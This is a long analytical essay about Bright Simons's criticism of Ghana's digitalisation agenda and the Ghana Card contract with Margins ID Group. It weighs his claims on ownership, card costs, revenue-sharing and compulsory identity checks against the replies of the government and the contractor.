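# Bright Simons on data, digital identity and technology governance in Africa

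## Who Bright Simons is and what he says about Ghana's digital state

Bright Simons is a Ghanaian technology entrepreneur and policy analyst. He founded mPedigree, a company that lets shoppers check by text message whether a medicine is genuine, and he is a vice-president of IMANI, a think tank in Accra where he has led research. Much of his writing is about the systems the Ghanaian state uses to identify people, store their data and collect money from them. He asks who chose a system, what it cost, who owns it, and whether anyone outside government could examine the design before the money was spent.

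### The entrepreneur and the think tank

In MIT Technology Review's *Bright Simons, 31*, a 2013 profile in his own words, Simons traces his activism to a Ghanaian boarding school where older pupils abused younger ones. He became student council president and campaigned against the abuse. He later studied astrophysics at Durham University in England, and in 2005 he led a group of doctoral students who wanted to give African farmers a cheap substitute for organic certification. A code on the produce would call up the farm's history. The scheme was too demanding for the farmers, so he applied the idea to medicines instead.

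mPedigree started in 2007 as a nonprofit. A manufacturer puts a random code under a scratch-off panel on each pack, the buyer texts the code to a free number, and an automatic reply confirms or rejects it. A code that turns up again and again gives away a copied label. MyJoyOnline's *The African Startup Using Phones to Spot Counterfeit Drugs* describes Simons dealing with one that people had checked 1,500 times in a few days, which came from fake morning-after pills in Nigeria. Most drug companies would not do business with a charity, so in 2009 he relaunched mPedigree as a business and kept a nonprofit arm, mainly for work with governments.

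Simons is therefore both a technology supplier and a critic of technology suppliers, and government rules create part of the demand for what he sells. In *How mPedigree built a business by combating counterfeit products*, published by How we made it in Africa, he said that Nigeria's government had set a labelling standard for companies and that mPedigree was one of the major contractors for the service. The study *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* reports that the rule requires a code on every pack of the listed antimalarial and antibacterial medicines, and that the regulator has contracts with five providers. Kenya requires labels on seed packets for small farmers, according to the Skoll Foundation, which funds social enterprises. mPedigree keeps its servers outside Ghana, where Simons thought hosting at a reasonable cost was nearly impossible.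 MyJoyOnline reported that the company expected its data on African consumers to become its most valuable asset.

Simons therefore knows from his own business experience how companies make money from compulsory verification. That makes his analysis of other people's contracts more credible, but it is also a reason to ask about his interests. Medicine labels are a different market from identity cards or airport gates, though, and experience in the trade does not by itself give him a stake in any particular dispute.

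Franklin Cudjoe founded the IMANI Center for Policy and Education in 2004. The On Think Tanks directory lists it as a nonprofit that teaches the benefits of free economies. Its American partner Atlas Network, a network of free-market think tanks, wrote in *IMANI celebrates 10 years as Ghana's public-sector watchdog* (2014) that IMANI examines government policies for value for money, due diligence and vested interests. IMANI has always relied more on the press than on a large staff. In an early description of itself, Afrik-News' *IMANI*, it reported having five employees and eight unpaid fellows and keeping a weekly index of its media citations. Simons was then its director of development. IMANI typically begins an intervention by publishing an essay or press statement that criticizes a contract in detail. Radio and television appearances follow and, in the bigger cases, a campaign to have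 the contract changed or cancelled.

Sources differ on his current title. Salzburg Global's *Bright A. Simons*, a biography from November 2025, uses the past tense when it says he led IMANI's research for more than a decade. Akorlie, in *Bright Simons emerges as leading voice for evidence-based policy, civic accountability*, an admiring Ghana News Agency profile, calls him an honorary vice-president and credits him with the word "katanomics", for the gap between political rhetoric and sound policy. Ghanaian newsrooms mostly just write "vice-president". IMANI and mPedigree also share personnel. IMANI's head of policy research and finance consulted for the company, according to the World Economic Forum's *Patrick Kwabena Stephenson*.

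Simons publishes some of his work under his name alone. In April 2025 he published an essay on his personal website about a gold mine, and the businessman Ibrahim Mahama sued him for defamation, seeking GH¢10 million (Adom Online, 2025). Simons responded by demanding that Mahama and his company formally admit 38 facts.

### The card, the data law and the digitalisation agenda

The Ghana Card is the national identity card, a chip card linked to its holder's biometrics. The National Identification Authority (NIA), a state agency created by a 2006 law, issues the card and keeps the register. A registration officer takes all ten of the applicant's fingerprints, scans their irises and photographs their face, and software compares the prints with every set on the register to prevent anyone from enrolling twice. Each person receives a permanent number. Someone with no birth certificate or passport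 can enrol if a relative who holds a card vouches for them.

Failing to register is not a crime, but the National Identification Authority (NIA)'s *Frequently Asked Questions* says the card is mandatory wherever a person must prove identity, from opening a bank account to registering land. It warns that people without one may be excluded from economic, social and political life. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Ghana*, a research note of December 2025, cites NIA counts of over 19 million people registered and over 18 million cards issued, in a population of about 34.6 million. Twelve public bodies and 77 private ones, including the police, banks and phone companies, can check identities against the register.

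The state runs the card through a public-private partnership (PPP), a long contract in which a private firm finances and helps run a public service and earns its money back over time. The firm belongs to Margins ID Group, a Ghanaian company. A PPP gives a government short of cash a working system sooner, but the obligations can outlast several parliaments, and the government may come to depend on the contractor's equipment and staff. Simons spends so much effort on contract terms because of these risks.

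Ghana's Data Protection Act, 2012 governs what all these bodies may do with personal data. An organisation that holds such data must register with the Data Protection Commission, the regulator created by the Act. It must collect data for a stated purpose, not later use it in ways that conflict with that purpose, and keep it secure. People can ask to see and correct the data an organisation holds about them, and the Commission can order an offender to comply. The Act has exemptions for national security, crime detection and tax collection, so some of the state's most intrusive uses of data fall partly outside it.

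Mahamudu Bawumia, a former deputy governor of the central bank, promoted the "digitalisation agenda" as vice-president from January 2017 until the government changed in January 2025. African Business' *Preparing Ghana for the fourth industrial revolution* (2024) describes him as its "chief apostle, instigator and overseer". The programme included the Ghana Card, digital addresses for all properties, online passports and driving licences, paperless ports, drones that fly medicines to rural clinics, and Ghana.gov, a single portal for government services and payments. It also included mobile money interoperability, which lets people send money between rival phone networks and into bank accounts.

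Bawumia had an economic theory behind the list. In a lecture at Ashesi University on 2 November 2021, which Peace FM Online reported, he said that a Ghanaian could be born, live a full life and die without appearing in any document. He argued that lenders charged high interest because they could not identify or trace borrowers, and that the tax authority had the same difficulty with taxpayers. If everybody had a number, an address and an account, credit should become cheaper and taxes easier to collect. Bawumia (2023), in *Speech at the 2023 African Development Conference*, described a central database that would link the identity register to passports, health insurance, bank accounts, SIM cards, mobile money and police records, with the Data Protection Act to protect privacy.

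### Simons's objection

Two days after the Ashesi lecture, Simons published a reply, *My little beef with Dr Bawumia’s digitisation agenda* (Simons 2021). He accepted the agenda's aims, agreeing that better medical records would save lives and that automation would leave officials fewer openings for corruption. He also welcomed a vice-president who cared about such things, but he objected to what he called "the HOW".

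He put much of the blame on procurement. He argued that government agencies let the purchase determine the project and spend too little time asking whether the product fits the problem, and that people with the right professional scepticism are rarely involved. He recalled a 1998 project to computerise the courts so that judges could stop writing out proceedings by hand. It cost $1.3 million and, he wrote, produced a compact disc containing the constitution and a couple of statutes.

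Simons's remedy is open debate. In the countries he holds up as models, the government publishes a position paper, asks technical bodies for comment, and only then looks for a contractor. In 2021 Ghana was preparing a central bank digital currency, an electronic form of the cedi, but had published no paper on how the system would create money or who could operate it. Simons knew of no major government technology project in the country that open debate had shaped. He conceded that parts of Ghana.gov seemed to work, and credited closer involvement of local technologists and a well-tested consortium model. That fits his theory, but it is a single case, and he added that it was still early.

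His more detailed example was GhanaPost GPS, the digital address system, which lays a grid over the country and gives each cell a code. Simons pointed out that it depends on location data from Google, which offers its own grid codes for free. The cells also don't follow the outlines of buildings. A big hotel such as the Kempinski in Accra covers dozens of cells, so it has dozens of possible addresses, and the plate on the gate shows whichever one somebody picked. Simons thought a courier could manage just as well with a WhatsApp location pin, and would have spent the money on helping Ghana Post deliver parcels to people's doors.

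Vokacom, the contractor, had already rejected the charge of copying. Its chief executive told Citi FM that the company had designed its own global addressing platform and that Ghana's app was a licensed version. Bawumia had defended the system as "value for money" in a statement that Citi FM carried. Whether Ghana needed to buy the software is a separate question from who wrote it. I think most readers would grant that taxation is the stronger defence, because a plate chosen from several possible codes can still serve as a property's only official label, provided the state keeps the list. Simons's point about duplicate codes counts more against the system as a navigation aid than as a property register. The University of Arizona's *Ghana address system failure offers lessons* supports him on consultation, reporting that decisions came from the vice-president's office with little local input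 and that residents responded with apathy and a poor understanding of the system.

Simons also attacked the plan to make the Ghana Card work as an electronic passport. Most countries put the chip in the passport booklet, he wrote, because travellers still need paper for visas and stamps. He argued that a Ghanaian flying home would normally have a passport, so the effort would be better spent on stopping foreigners from obtaining documents meant for citizens. The National Identification Authority itself limits the card to journeys that need no immigration stamp, and to Ghanaians abroad who want to come home without a visa. The second use has some value for Ghanaians who travel on foreign passports, a case Simons barely addresses.

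On radio the same week, Citinewsroom reported, he described the result as a cycle in which the state describes a problem in very general terms, spends millions, discovers that it misdiagnosed the problem and spends again. He also complained of a "complete disregard for technical consultation".

By January 2022 he had become more critical. In a television interview that MasemTVGh (2022) covered on 20 January, he granted "some bright spots" but said the programme as a whole was "not transformative". Citinewsroom listed the Ghana Card, the re-registration of SIM cards, the address system and the medical drones among his examples of incoherent policy. The press accounts give little detail about how these policies conflicted. His essay gives a clearer example of the NIA trying to make government workers get a Ghana Card or lose their salaries, although the state already held their biometrics in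 a payroll database.

He also worried that the agenda was "so hyper-branded" and the political stakes so high. Presumably his concern was that once a project carries a politician's name, an official who reports a flaw damages a candidate, and a critic who reports one looks like an opponent. In remarks that MyJoyOnline also carried, Simons said he had been impressed until he concluded that Bawumia was using technology to win over young voters, and that he now regarded the effort as political PR. This claim about motive is much harder to establish than his points about design, which don't depend on it, since a politician who wants votes can still build a good payment system.

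### The government's answer

Bawumia's best reply on branding is that nothing had progressed without a political sponsor. In a 2022 lecture, *Speech On Ghana's Role In Shaping Africa's Economic Transformation Through Digitalization*, he recalled that Ghana first issued identity cards in some border regions in 1973, that the project stalled, and that governments returned to it in 1987 and 2001. The laws were largely in place by 2017, but he argued that "major executive buy-in" was missing. Wiafe (2024), in *Digitalisation is key to addressing Ghana's economic challenges*, reported that when critics accused Bawumia of hiding from Ghana's economic troubles behind technology, he answered that digitalisation was central to his economic plan.

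He had numbers too, most of them from the 2022 lecture.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Passport applications | 16,232 (2017) | 498,963 online (2021) |
| Passport revenue | GH¢1.1 million (2017) | GH¢56.7 million (2021) |
| Average yearly revenue from vehicle and licence services | GH¢71.5 million (2013–2016) | GH¢168.4 million (2017–2020) |
| Adults with a tax identification number | 4% (2017) | 85% (2022) |

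Bawumia added that over 90 percent of adults now had a bank account or a mobile money account that worked like one. A biometric audit of the National Service payroll had found 14,027 ghost workers, paid names with no real person behind them, and saved GH¢112 million, about $15 million. African Business' *Ghana's extraordinary digitalisation makeover* (2024) reports that in 2022 state auditors said they had removed as many as 140,000 fake names from the government payroll. Supporters also told Citinewsroom that online applications had put the "goro boys", the middlemen at the passport and licensing offices, out of business.

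The payroll savings are the most persuasive of these figures, because biometric registers are good at matching fingerprints to names. The passport comparison is weaker. 16,232 looks far too low for a whole country's yearly demand, so part of the rise may be people moving from paper forms to the website. The leap in tax numbers came from a decision to treat every Ghana Card number as a tax number, which added millions of adults to the tax authority's records but did not itself make any of them pay tax.

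Revenue is the better test there, and it rose slowly. The IMF's *Ghana* (2022) put tax revenue at 12 percent of GDP and quoted a deputy central bank governor who expected about 16 percent by the end of that year. In 2023 Bawumia gave the ratio as 14.0 percent and said that owners paid tax on only 9 percent of properties, although the state had by then assigned addresses to about 8.5 million properties. Ghana had been through an economic crisis, and a new property tax platform was just being introduced, so the agenda's defenders could fairly ask for more time.

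Aziamor-Mensah (2021), in *Bawumia's lecture on digitisation*, checked two "first in Africa" claims from the Ashesi lecture and rated both false. Nigeria had a motor insurance database about ten years before Ghana, and Tanzania had connected its mobile money networks by 2014. These findings support the worry about branding, though they don't show that Ghana's versions failed to work.

Other Ghanaian academics have reached mixed verdicts. Samuel Tweneboah-Koduah, a technology lecturer, told Joy News that what Bawumia called digitalisation was closer to automation, as MyJoyOnline reported. WEE-Ghana's *Ghana’s Digitalisation Drive Delivers Uneven Gains in Financial Inclusion*, from a University of Ghana policy meeting, attributes the only partial gains to gaps in electricity and internet access. Bawumia himself put internet penetration at 53 percent in 2023.

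IMANI's own president, Franklin Cudjoe, ended up closer to Bawumia's view than to Simons's. After the change of government, he said that the digitalisation drive had "yielded tangible results", and according to MyJoyOnline he relied on official statistics that linked higher growth in 2024 to digitalisation. Digitalisation could have raised growth even if, as Simons complains, particular projects cost too much or solved the wrong problem. Cudjoe still wanted the new government to work on cybersecurity and rural internet access.

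## The Ghana Card contract: who owns the system and who is paid

Simons objects to the Ghana Card mostly because of the contract behind it. By November 2023 he was attacking the card in posts as a money-making scheme for private investors, as GhanaWeb reported in *Ghana Card has become a profit-chasing octopus* (2023). His fullest statement is "No, Ghana Card is NOT 'for' Ghana; it is RIPPING OFF Ghana", an essay on his website that was circulating by May 2024.

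In the essay, which Tigpost quoted at length, Simons argued that Margins owns the main technology, so the state must buy its printed cards, biometric devices and system integration from it. He called the state's ownership of the data "meaningless" because nobody can operate the system without Margins. He described the NIA as a "zombie" that can neither write specifications nor supervise its contractor. He wrote that each card costs Ghana nearly 20 times what Rwanda pays for a similar one, and that the state itself will end up paying the $1.44 billion the system is supposed to earn by 2033, nearly all of which will go to Margins.

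Mussa Dankwah, a specialist in public-private partnerships, answered claim by claim in a Citi Newsroom article. He advised on the project from 2011 to 2018 and wrote its feasibility study and financial models. He also sat on the boards of Margins ID Group and its card factory, and was an executive director in the group from 2018 to 2022. He is therefore defending his own work, but on several points his account matches figures that the NIA gave in 2018, years before this dispute.

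### How Margins got the contract

The national card grew out of a partnership that the NIA and a Margins company began in 2012 to register foreigners living in Ghana. In 2014 a finance ministry committee allowed them to plan an extension to all citizens. The partners wanted to charge people for the card. Dankwah says that P.V. Obeng, who chaired the committee, insisted that everyone's first card be free, so the partners had to find another way to repay the investor. Most of the later argument about money stems from that decision.

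A new government took office in 2017 and set up a technical committee of 16, mainly technology and operations heads from state bodies. Ken Attafuah, then acting head of the NIA, chaired it. He described its work in a June 2018 statement that Starr FM carried in full, in which he denied an MP's accusations of corruption and the MP's claim that an Indian company could do the job for $50 million. The committee heard from 15 possible suppliers but took no bids. All but two members favoured expanding the existing arrangement with Margins, and in May 2017 the government told the NIA to negotiate with the company. The NIA and Margins signed the contract on 16 April 2018, after the procurement authority had carried out two value-for-money audits, the cabinet had given its approval and Parliament had granted a tax waiver.

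Tech Labari's *Meet Margins Group, The Company Behind The Ghana Card* describes the contract award as competitive bidding, but Attafuah's account doesn't support that. The audits and approvals were real checks, but an auditor can only judge whether a price looks reasonable, and nobody learned what a rival would have charged for the same system.

Margins has since won an open tender abroad. In January 2026 it signed a contract to design, build, finance, jointly operate and eventually hand over a national identity system for The Gambia. Eleven companies entered the tender and three were shortlisted, according to Darko's *Margins beats global firms to win The Gambia’s ID contract* (2026), which relies heavily on the company's own account. Gambian officials had inspected the Ghanaian system several times. Their interior minister said that two earlier attempts at a national system had failed and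 that knowledge transfer was "very important to us". By July the system was live, according to B&FT's *Margins delivers first GAM ID* (2026). The win is good evidence that Margins can compete on its merits, but it is little help in judging the price Ghanaians pay, because the company never had to defend that price against another bidder.

### What the state owns

Simons's first claim is too broad. The core of the system is the central site, the hardware and software that hold and process the register. Dankwah wrote that the original plan left all the project's assets in private hands until the debts were repaid, but that the government considered this a security risk and chose to buy the central site. Under the contract, he added, the Margins project company, IMS II, neither owns the site nor has a lien on it, so it can't seize the equipment over an unpaid bill. Attafuah's 2018 statement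 likewise lists the central site, including the software that matches fingerprints and the system that manages encryption keys, among the things the state would buy with its $124 million share of the first year's costs.

IMS II owns much of what surrounds that core, including the mobile workstations where officers register people, the card printers and the card-issuing systems. NIA staff operate this equipment with technical help from IMS II. The company also paid for the verification platforms, which banks and other institutions use to check identities, and it runs them until the contract ends and the state takes them over. The platforms sit in the NIA's data centre and mirror the central database.

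Moses Baiden, the founder and chief executive of Margins, told MPs that the contract makes it illegal for his company to keep data, according to the Daily Graphic's *Parliament c’ttees commend Margins ID Group*. That can be true even though the company operates a mirror of the register inside a state building. But operating the mirror means Margins runs the part of the system that handles daily checks and brings in most of the fees.

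An earlier dispute was also about ownership. In August 2022 Simons posted that a French company had until recently owned the Ghana Card's design and that the country had to pay to get it. The NIA called the post a "mix of half-truth, insinuation, self-praise and alarmism" in a press release that 3News (2022) printed, but in the same release it confirmed most of what he had said. The French company Sagem Morpho designed the card in 2008, its successor IDEMIA owned the rights by 2017, and the NIA bought them. The NIA's stronger objection was that the original contract barred the company from using the artwork for anyone but Ghana, so the foreign firm's right had little practical use. Simons had also used "until recently" to cover a gap of five years.

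### Whether the state could manage without Margins

A ministry can own a system without being able to run it alone. It may hold legal title to a server but need the supplier to repair the software or move the data to another system. Engineers call this vendor lock-in, when a customer stays with a supplier because replacing it would cost too much or interrupt the service for too long. In an opinion piece for MyJoyOnline, Sampson Ntiamoah, who heads a cybersecurity company, proposed asking who manages the encryption keys, who controls the servers, who updates the system, and who could operate it alone. Dankwah's list of assets only partly settles these questions, because the owner of a key-management system may not know how to use it.

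Dankwah did address skills, writing that the contract obliges IMS II to train NIA personnel every year and that the agency already has all the staff it needs. NIA employees provide first-level support, which normally means fixing routine faults, and IMS II provides second-level support for problems they can't solve. Outside specialists provide a third level, which the project has seldom needed and only for four of the system's 18 subsystems.

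So Simons goes too far if he means that NIA officials are helpless bystanders. But in Dankwah's description, the contractor still steps in whenever a problem gets difficult. Baiden stated in *Achieving Interoperability*, a 2026 conference presentation, that "no private actor owns the system" and, on the same slide, that Margins had built all 27 of its subsystems. Both are plausible, and together they describe lock-in quite well. A test in which NIA staff ran the system for some months without IMS II would be much better evidence than training records.

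Dankwah conceded, apparently without meaning to, that the government can't easily buy its cards elsewhere. Supplying them is IMS II's job under the contract, and he explained that, for security, ordinary card printers can't print them. The government could buy central-site equipment on the open market, provided that it worked with everything already there. His defence was that one large, experienced buyer gets good terms. When chip prices soared during the pandemic, he wrote, IMS II kept supplying cards and absorbed the increase itself. A state agency buying year by year would probably have paid the higher price, but the state gives up its choice of supplier in return for that protection.

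By early 2023, the NIA couldn't get access to about 3.5 million blank cards in a bonded warehouse. 3News reported that IMS had denied access because the agency owed it a considerable sum. The finance minister told Parliament that the government had arranged a GH¢100 million bank facility to release the cards, according to Starr FM's *Chiana-Paga MP lambasts Gov’t over latest borrowing to clear NIA Gh¢100m debt* (2023). MyJoyOnline reported that the state paid the sum in two parts, GH¢80 million and then GH¢20 million.

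The state owned the central database throughout this episode but still couldn't give people their cards. This is a practical example of Simons's point about meaningless ownership, although it concerns the supply of cards rather than the data. The government had no other supplier to turn to, though any unpaid supplier might have stopped deliveries, and a government with no money would have had trouble finding a second one.

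The "zombie" charge is less well supported. Dankwah replied that in a partnership of this kind the state specifies outputs, such as how many people the system must register, and leaves the contractor to choose the equipment. He argued that governments that dictate equipment take back the risk of a bad design and end up in costly disputes. This is a fair answer to the complaint about specifications, but it doesn't address supervision, since the NIA must still judge whether an upgrade is worth its price. Tigpost reported that Simons saw further proof of incompetence when a user of the social network X accused the NIA of copying web pages from agencies in the United Arab Emirates. Copied web pages are embarrassing, but they are weak evidence of how the NIA manages a biometric database.

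He also called some senior parliamentarians praise-singers for Margins. Members of two committees did commend the company after touring its factory in early 2024, a visit the Daily Graphic covered. They had gone to learn about its operations, and one of the MPs who praised the card, Dominic Ayine, belonged to the opposition.

### What a card costs

The claim about Rwanda depends on a price for each country, and there are several for Ghana alone. Tech Labari gives a total of $1.2 billion for 89 million cards over 15 years, or about $13.50 per card. Dankwah attributed $690 million of that total to IMS II, or about $7.75 per card across the same 89 million. The NIA's own figure is $5.40.

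The $7.75 figure is misleading because it averages IMS II's $690 million over all 89 million cards, and that money pays only for the cards with chips. Attafuah breaks the total down into 52.2 million of these smart cards, for people aged 15 and over, and 37.2 million cheaper cards with a printed barcode, for children. The NIA pays for the barcode cards from a separate budget of $531 million, which also covers its offices and staff. Dividing the company's costs by the cards it supplies gives about $13.20 per card.

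| What the figure counts | Cost per card |
|---|---|
| Whole project, divided by all 89 million cards | about $13.50 |
| IMS II's costs, divided by all 89 million cards | about $7.75 |
| IMS II's costs, divided by 52.2 million smart cards | about $13.20 |
| NIA's quoted price for a smart card | $5.40 |
| NIA's quoted price for a barcode card | $1.50 |
| Simons's 2022 estimate for a blank smart card and printing | under $2.30 |

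At $5.40 each, 52.2 million smart cards would cost about $282 million, or roughly two-fifths of IMS II's budget. The rest covers items such as maintenance and the technical upgrade due every five years. The NIA's price of $5.40 and the much higher $13.50 can therefore both be right. The lower figure is better for judging whether Ghana is overpaying for the physical cards. The higher one is a better guide to the cost of having a national identity system at all, though it includes salaries that the state would have to pay under any contract.

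Baiden gave MPs another figure, $180 million for 30 million cards, or $6 each. He said all 30 million were already "in people's pockets", but in the same briefing he said fewer than 18 million had been printed.

Simons had drawn this distinction himself. In an August 2022 essay on MyJoyOnline, he criticised SSNIT, the state pension fund, for treating the $7 cost of its membership card as the price of a physical card. He pointed out that most of the $7 went on things like enrolling people's biometrics, and put a blank smart card with more memory than Ghana's, plus printing, at under $2.30 on the open market. Two years later, Dankwah made almost the same argument against him, insisting that the price of a Ghana Card covers everything needed to get it to its holder. If Simons's $2.30 is right, the NIA's $5.40 is more than double the price of the bare card, which is worth querying but is far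 from 20 times.

The multiple therefore depends on the Rwandan card, and the two defenders of Ghana's contract describe different ones. Dankwah wrote that Rwanda's card has a barcode but no chip, and that applicants pay 500 francs for it, about 40 US cents. He calculated that Simons's multiple would imply a price of about 28 cents. In the defence that Tigpost reproduced, the NIA compared the Ghana Card with a Rwandan chip card that people would be able to buy for $18.17. Most likely, Rwanda had a basic card for everyone and planned an optional smart card.

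Neither comparison is like for like. A card that costs a few cents is almost certainly a barcode card, not the "similar smartcard" of Simons's essay. It should be compared with Ghana's own $1.50 barcode card, which costs about four times as much as the Rwandan fee. The $18.17 card is closer to Ghana's smartcard, but it has a smaller chip, and the figure is what the buyer pays, which may include a profit or a tax. Simons's "nearly 20 times" is therefore not a valid comparison, and the NIA's suggestion that Ghana got its cards for less than a third of Rwanda's price is also unreliable.

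Most of the extra capability that Ghana paid for is also still unused. The chip has room for 14 applications, but Baiden's 2026 slides list only one, the electronic passport, as active.

### Where the money comes from

Under the first design, Margins would have financed all the equipment and taken 80 percent of the revenue, leaving 20 percent for the NIA. According to Dankwah, the government switched at the last minute to availability payments with a minimum revenue guarantee. An availability payment is a regular sum that the state owes for a working system, regardless of how much people use it. The guarantee requires the state to make up the difference if the project earns less than an agreed amount.

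Institutions pay a fee for each identity check, and people pay to replace a card or change their details. These fees are supposed to go into an escrow account and be paid out in a set order. An NIA lawyer described the account at a 2025 conference covered in Biometric Update's *Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya reveal revenue generation models from national ID programs*. IMS II first receives its fixed costs, the interest on its loans and a return for its shareholders of up to 17 percent. From any money left, the government takes back whatever it has paid under the guarantee and the cost of running the NIA. The state then gets 60 percent of the remainder and IMS II gets 40 percent.

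In 2022 Simons wrote of a guaranteed 17 percent annual return on investment and gave the total investment as $1.2 billion. The 17 percent applies only to equity, the shareholders' own money, though a reader could easily take it to apply to the whole $1.2 billion, which includes the NIA's costs. If a company needs $100 million, borrows $70 million and puts in $30 million, a 17 percent return on equity is $5.1 million a year, on top of the interest on the loan, rather than $17 million. Dankwah's word "capped" could also mislead. The guarantee protects the company from low revenue, so the 17 percent is closer to a target than to a distant ceiling, and the 40 percent share of any surplus could take the company above it.

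Going by the 2018 budget, Simons is wrong that IMS II receives "virtually all" of the $1.44 billion. If the NIA's $531 million comes out of that revenue, as Attafuah said it would, at most $909 million, or 63 percent, remains for IMS II. Simons's description fits the abandoned 80:20 design better than the contract the government signed, as does Tech Labari's statement that Margins gives the NIA a fifth of its revenue.

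Simons's claim about who pays was better supported. The NIA had declared that "IMS will not be given any money by the Government of Ghana", and that proceeds from the project would cover every cost after the first year. Dankwah objected that nobody had promised a cost-neutral project, but Simons had reported the official line fairly. The government then had to find GH¢100 million in 2023 to release the blank cards. Later that year Attafuah said the government still owed about $80 million for card production, according to Biometric Update's *Ghana’s identity authority claims $80M debt from government over ID card production*. He told MyJoyOnline that the debt was in dollars. The fees come in cedis, so such a debt becomes harder to pay off when the cedi falls.

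Simons called the revenues a sham because they "come from the same government". Dankwah listed the expected customers as the health insurer, SSNIT, the passport and driving licence offices, banks and phone companies. The first four are public bodies, and in 2022 Simons had predicted that institutions like these wouldn't have the money. His prediction has partly come true. In August 2025 the NIA disconnected the Ghana Revenue Authority, the tax agency, over an alleged debt of GH¢376 million, and this delayed the clearance of goods at the ports. Mohammed (2025) reported that the tax agency denied the issue was unpaid fees and cited a legacy debt and unresolved regulatory issues. MyJoyOnline reported that late payments from government agencies often tie up a significant part of the NIA's budget.

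The health insurer did pay the NIA GH¢250 million for three million cards, about GH¢83 each, under a plan to supply children aged six to 14. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the payment in October 2026, asking why the money hadn't gone to maternal healthcare when the NIA has its own income, according to *PAC Blasts NHIA Over GH¢250m Ghana Card Funding* (2026). GH¢83 is between $5.50 and $8, depending on the exchange rate on the day of payment. The NIA once quoted $1.50 for a child's card, so either these children are getting a more expensive card or the payment covers more than the card.

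Payments between public bodies may still save the state money overall, even after Margins is paid, if the health insurer stops printing its own cards and buying its own fingerprint software. Dankwah wrote that the original business case found more than $4 billion of such savings over the life of the project. In 2022, officials said that SSNIT, the pension fund, would save $30 million a year, and Simons tested the claim. He calculated that the fund was adding fewer than 10,000 active members a year, so at $2.30 a card it would save about $23,000. His figure is too low because he left out replacement cards, but the official figure was hardly credible, since SSNIT's entire operating budget was around $40 million. SSNIT would also have to pay for identity checks, at perhaps five cents each, and Simons thought these fees could reach several million dollars a year.

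Fees from private customers such as banks matter here because they bring the state new money, unlike fees from the tax agency. Parliament has recently received less information about the project. The Ministry of Finance's *2024 Annual Report on Public Private Partnership Projects* (2025) had a section on the identity project, with tables of its costs, revenue and government support. The ministry's *2025 Annual Report on Public Private Partnership Projects* (2026) covers one new shopping centre and bus terminal and the projects planned for 2026, but has no figures for the Ghana Card.

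The contract allows the two sides to revisit its terms every five years, and Dankwah suggested that the government could use a review to change its requirements and lower the cost. Counting from the signing, the first review was due in 2023 and the next is due in 2028. In 2023 the state was about $80 million behind on its payments, which left it in a weak position to negotiate a better deal.

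## Compulsory identity checks and access to personal data

Simons objects to the contract but not to having a national identity card. In February 2016, at a discussion in the World Bank's Accra office, he asked for a better card than the one the state was piloting. The pilot card relied on a barcode to bring up biometric data, and he called the lack of a chip "very dangerous". According to Citi FM's *Bright Simons calls for chip-fixed National ID* (2016), he wanted a chip that the system could read and write to, so that it could control access. He also questioned the regulation that makes the card compulsory for many transactions. He thought the Supreme Court might strike it down, because the state would struggle to justify refusing benefits to someone who could prove citizenship in another way.

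The Ghana Card has the chip Simons asked for, but some people had trouble registering for it. In November 2018 the NIA turned people away from registration centres at Adenta, near Accra, because they had no digital address. Nyabor reported in *Bright Simons questions NIA's Digital Address requirement for Ghana card* (2018) that Simons asked on Facebook how the state could tie the card to an untested system when Accra alone had about 120,000 homeless people and the country had an estimated 5.4 million slum dwellers. The requirement is harder for homeless people to meet than for slum dwellers. GhanaPost GPS has a code for every patch of ground, so a slum dweller can get one with a smartphone or some help, but a homeless person has no fixed location to register.

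A lawyer, Francis Kwarteng Arthur, sued to have the address requirement removed. The High Court dismissed his case without settling the main question, which the judge thought belonged to the Supreme Court. The judge also found no evidence of discrimination, since nobody had shown that the NIA let others register without an address. *Digital Identity in Ghana*, a 2021 legal assessment by Oduro-Marfo and Falconer, commissioned by Research ICT Africa and the Centre for Internet and Society, notes that the government later set out to give every home a free address, which still leaves out people without homes.

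Simons put his position most clearly on the radio and television programme Newsfile, after the government had twice postponed a deadline for linking phone numbers to the card. He said "a free nationwide multifunctional card is a great thing", because many people can't afford a passport. MyJoyOnline reported that he objected to making it the only accepted document because that would turn it into an instrument for the elite "to beat poor people". He said the Electoral Commission's plan to accept nothing else from new voters made no rational sense.

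### What happens when only one document counts

In 2016, Simons questioned Regulation 7 of the National Identity Register Regulations, 2012, which requires the Ghana Card for banking, land registration, SIM cards, health insurance, passports, taxes and most government services. The NIA can add to the list. In *Buy-in or force-in to the Ghana Card?*, Oduro-Marfo and Falconer called this a "force-in" approach. They noted that officials had been more flexible in 2020, when people without the card could register to vote with a passport or have a registered voter vouch for them. They hoped that the coming SIM registration would also allow alternatives.

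From 1 October 2021, owners of about 40 million phone subscriptions had to link them to a Ghana Card. Customers first entered their card details. They then took the card and a digital address code to a registration centre, where an agent photographed both sides of the card, compared the customer's face with the picture on it, and took fingerprints. Customers who missed the deadline risked losing their number and the use of any mobile money account attached to it.

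A person could be excluded from this process before reaching the centre. Someone without the right papers, a relative to vouch for them or an address couldn't enrol for a card. Someone who had enrolled might still be waiting for the NIA to print it. A valid passport or driving licence didn't help in either case.

According to the ministry, customers had linked 14,091,542 SIMs by 17 March 2022, two weeks before the first deadline, but agents had completed only 10,348,532 biometric captures. In an opinion article published by Citinewsroom (2022), Melvin Tarlue wrote that more than 7.5 million citizens and residents still had no Ghana Card, which the ministry gave as a reason for extending the deadline to 31 July. In February 2023 the ministry threatened to disconnect incomplete registrations after 10 March. Around that time, the NIA couldn't get 3.5 million blank cards out of a warehouse, so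 some people faced disconnection because the state couldn't supply their cards.

Foreigners had to pay $120 for their version of the card before they could register a SIM that cost about GH¢3. Tarlue, a Liberian journalist, had heard that some were asking Ghanaian friends to register SIMs for them. His evidence is anecdotal, but the price of the card gave foreigners an obvious incentive to do this. Each SIM registered this way puts the wrong name in a database that the state built to trace people.

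The state had a serious reason for refusing other documents. Before 2021 a buyer could register a SIM with any common identity card. Vodafone later admitted in court that salespeople had registered SIMs in advance and sold them to customers who had no card with them. Police would have had little chance of tracing a fraudster who used such a SIM. Accepting several kinds of document also lets one person register under several identities, which the NIA's check for duplicate fingerprints is meant to prevent. The communications minister, Ursula Owusu-Ekuful, said that re-registration would reduce crime and mobile money fraud and show how many genuine SIMs were in use. Each person could register at most ten SIMs. The victims of mobile money fraud surely include many of the poor customers Simons wanted to protect, so a lax rule would have hurt them too.

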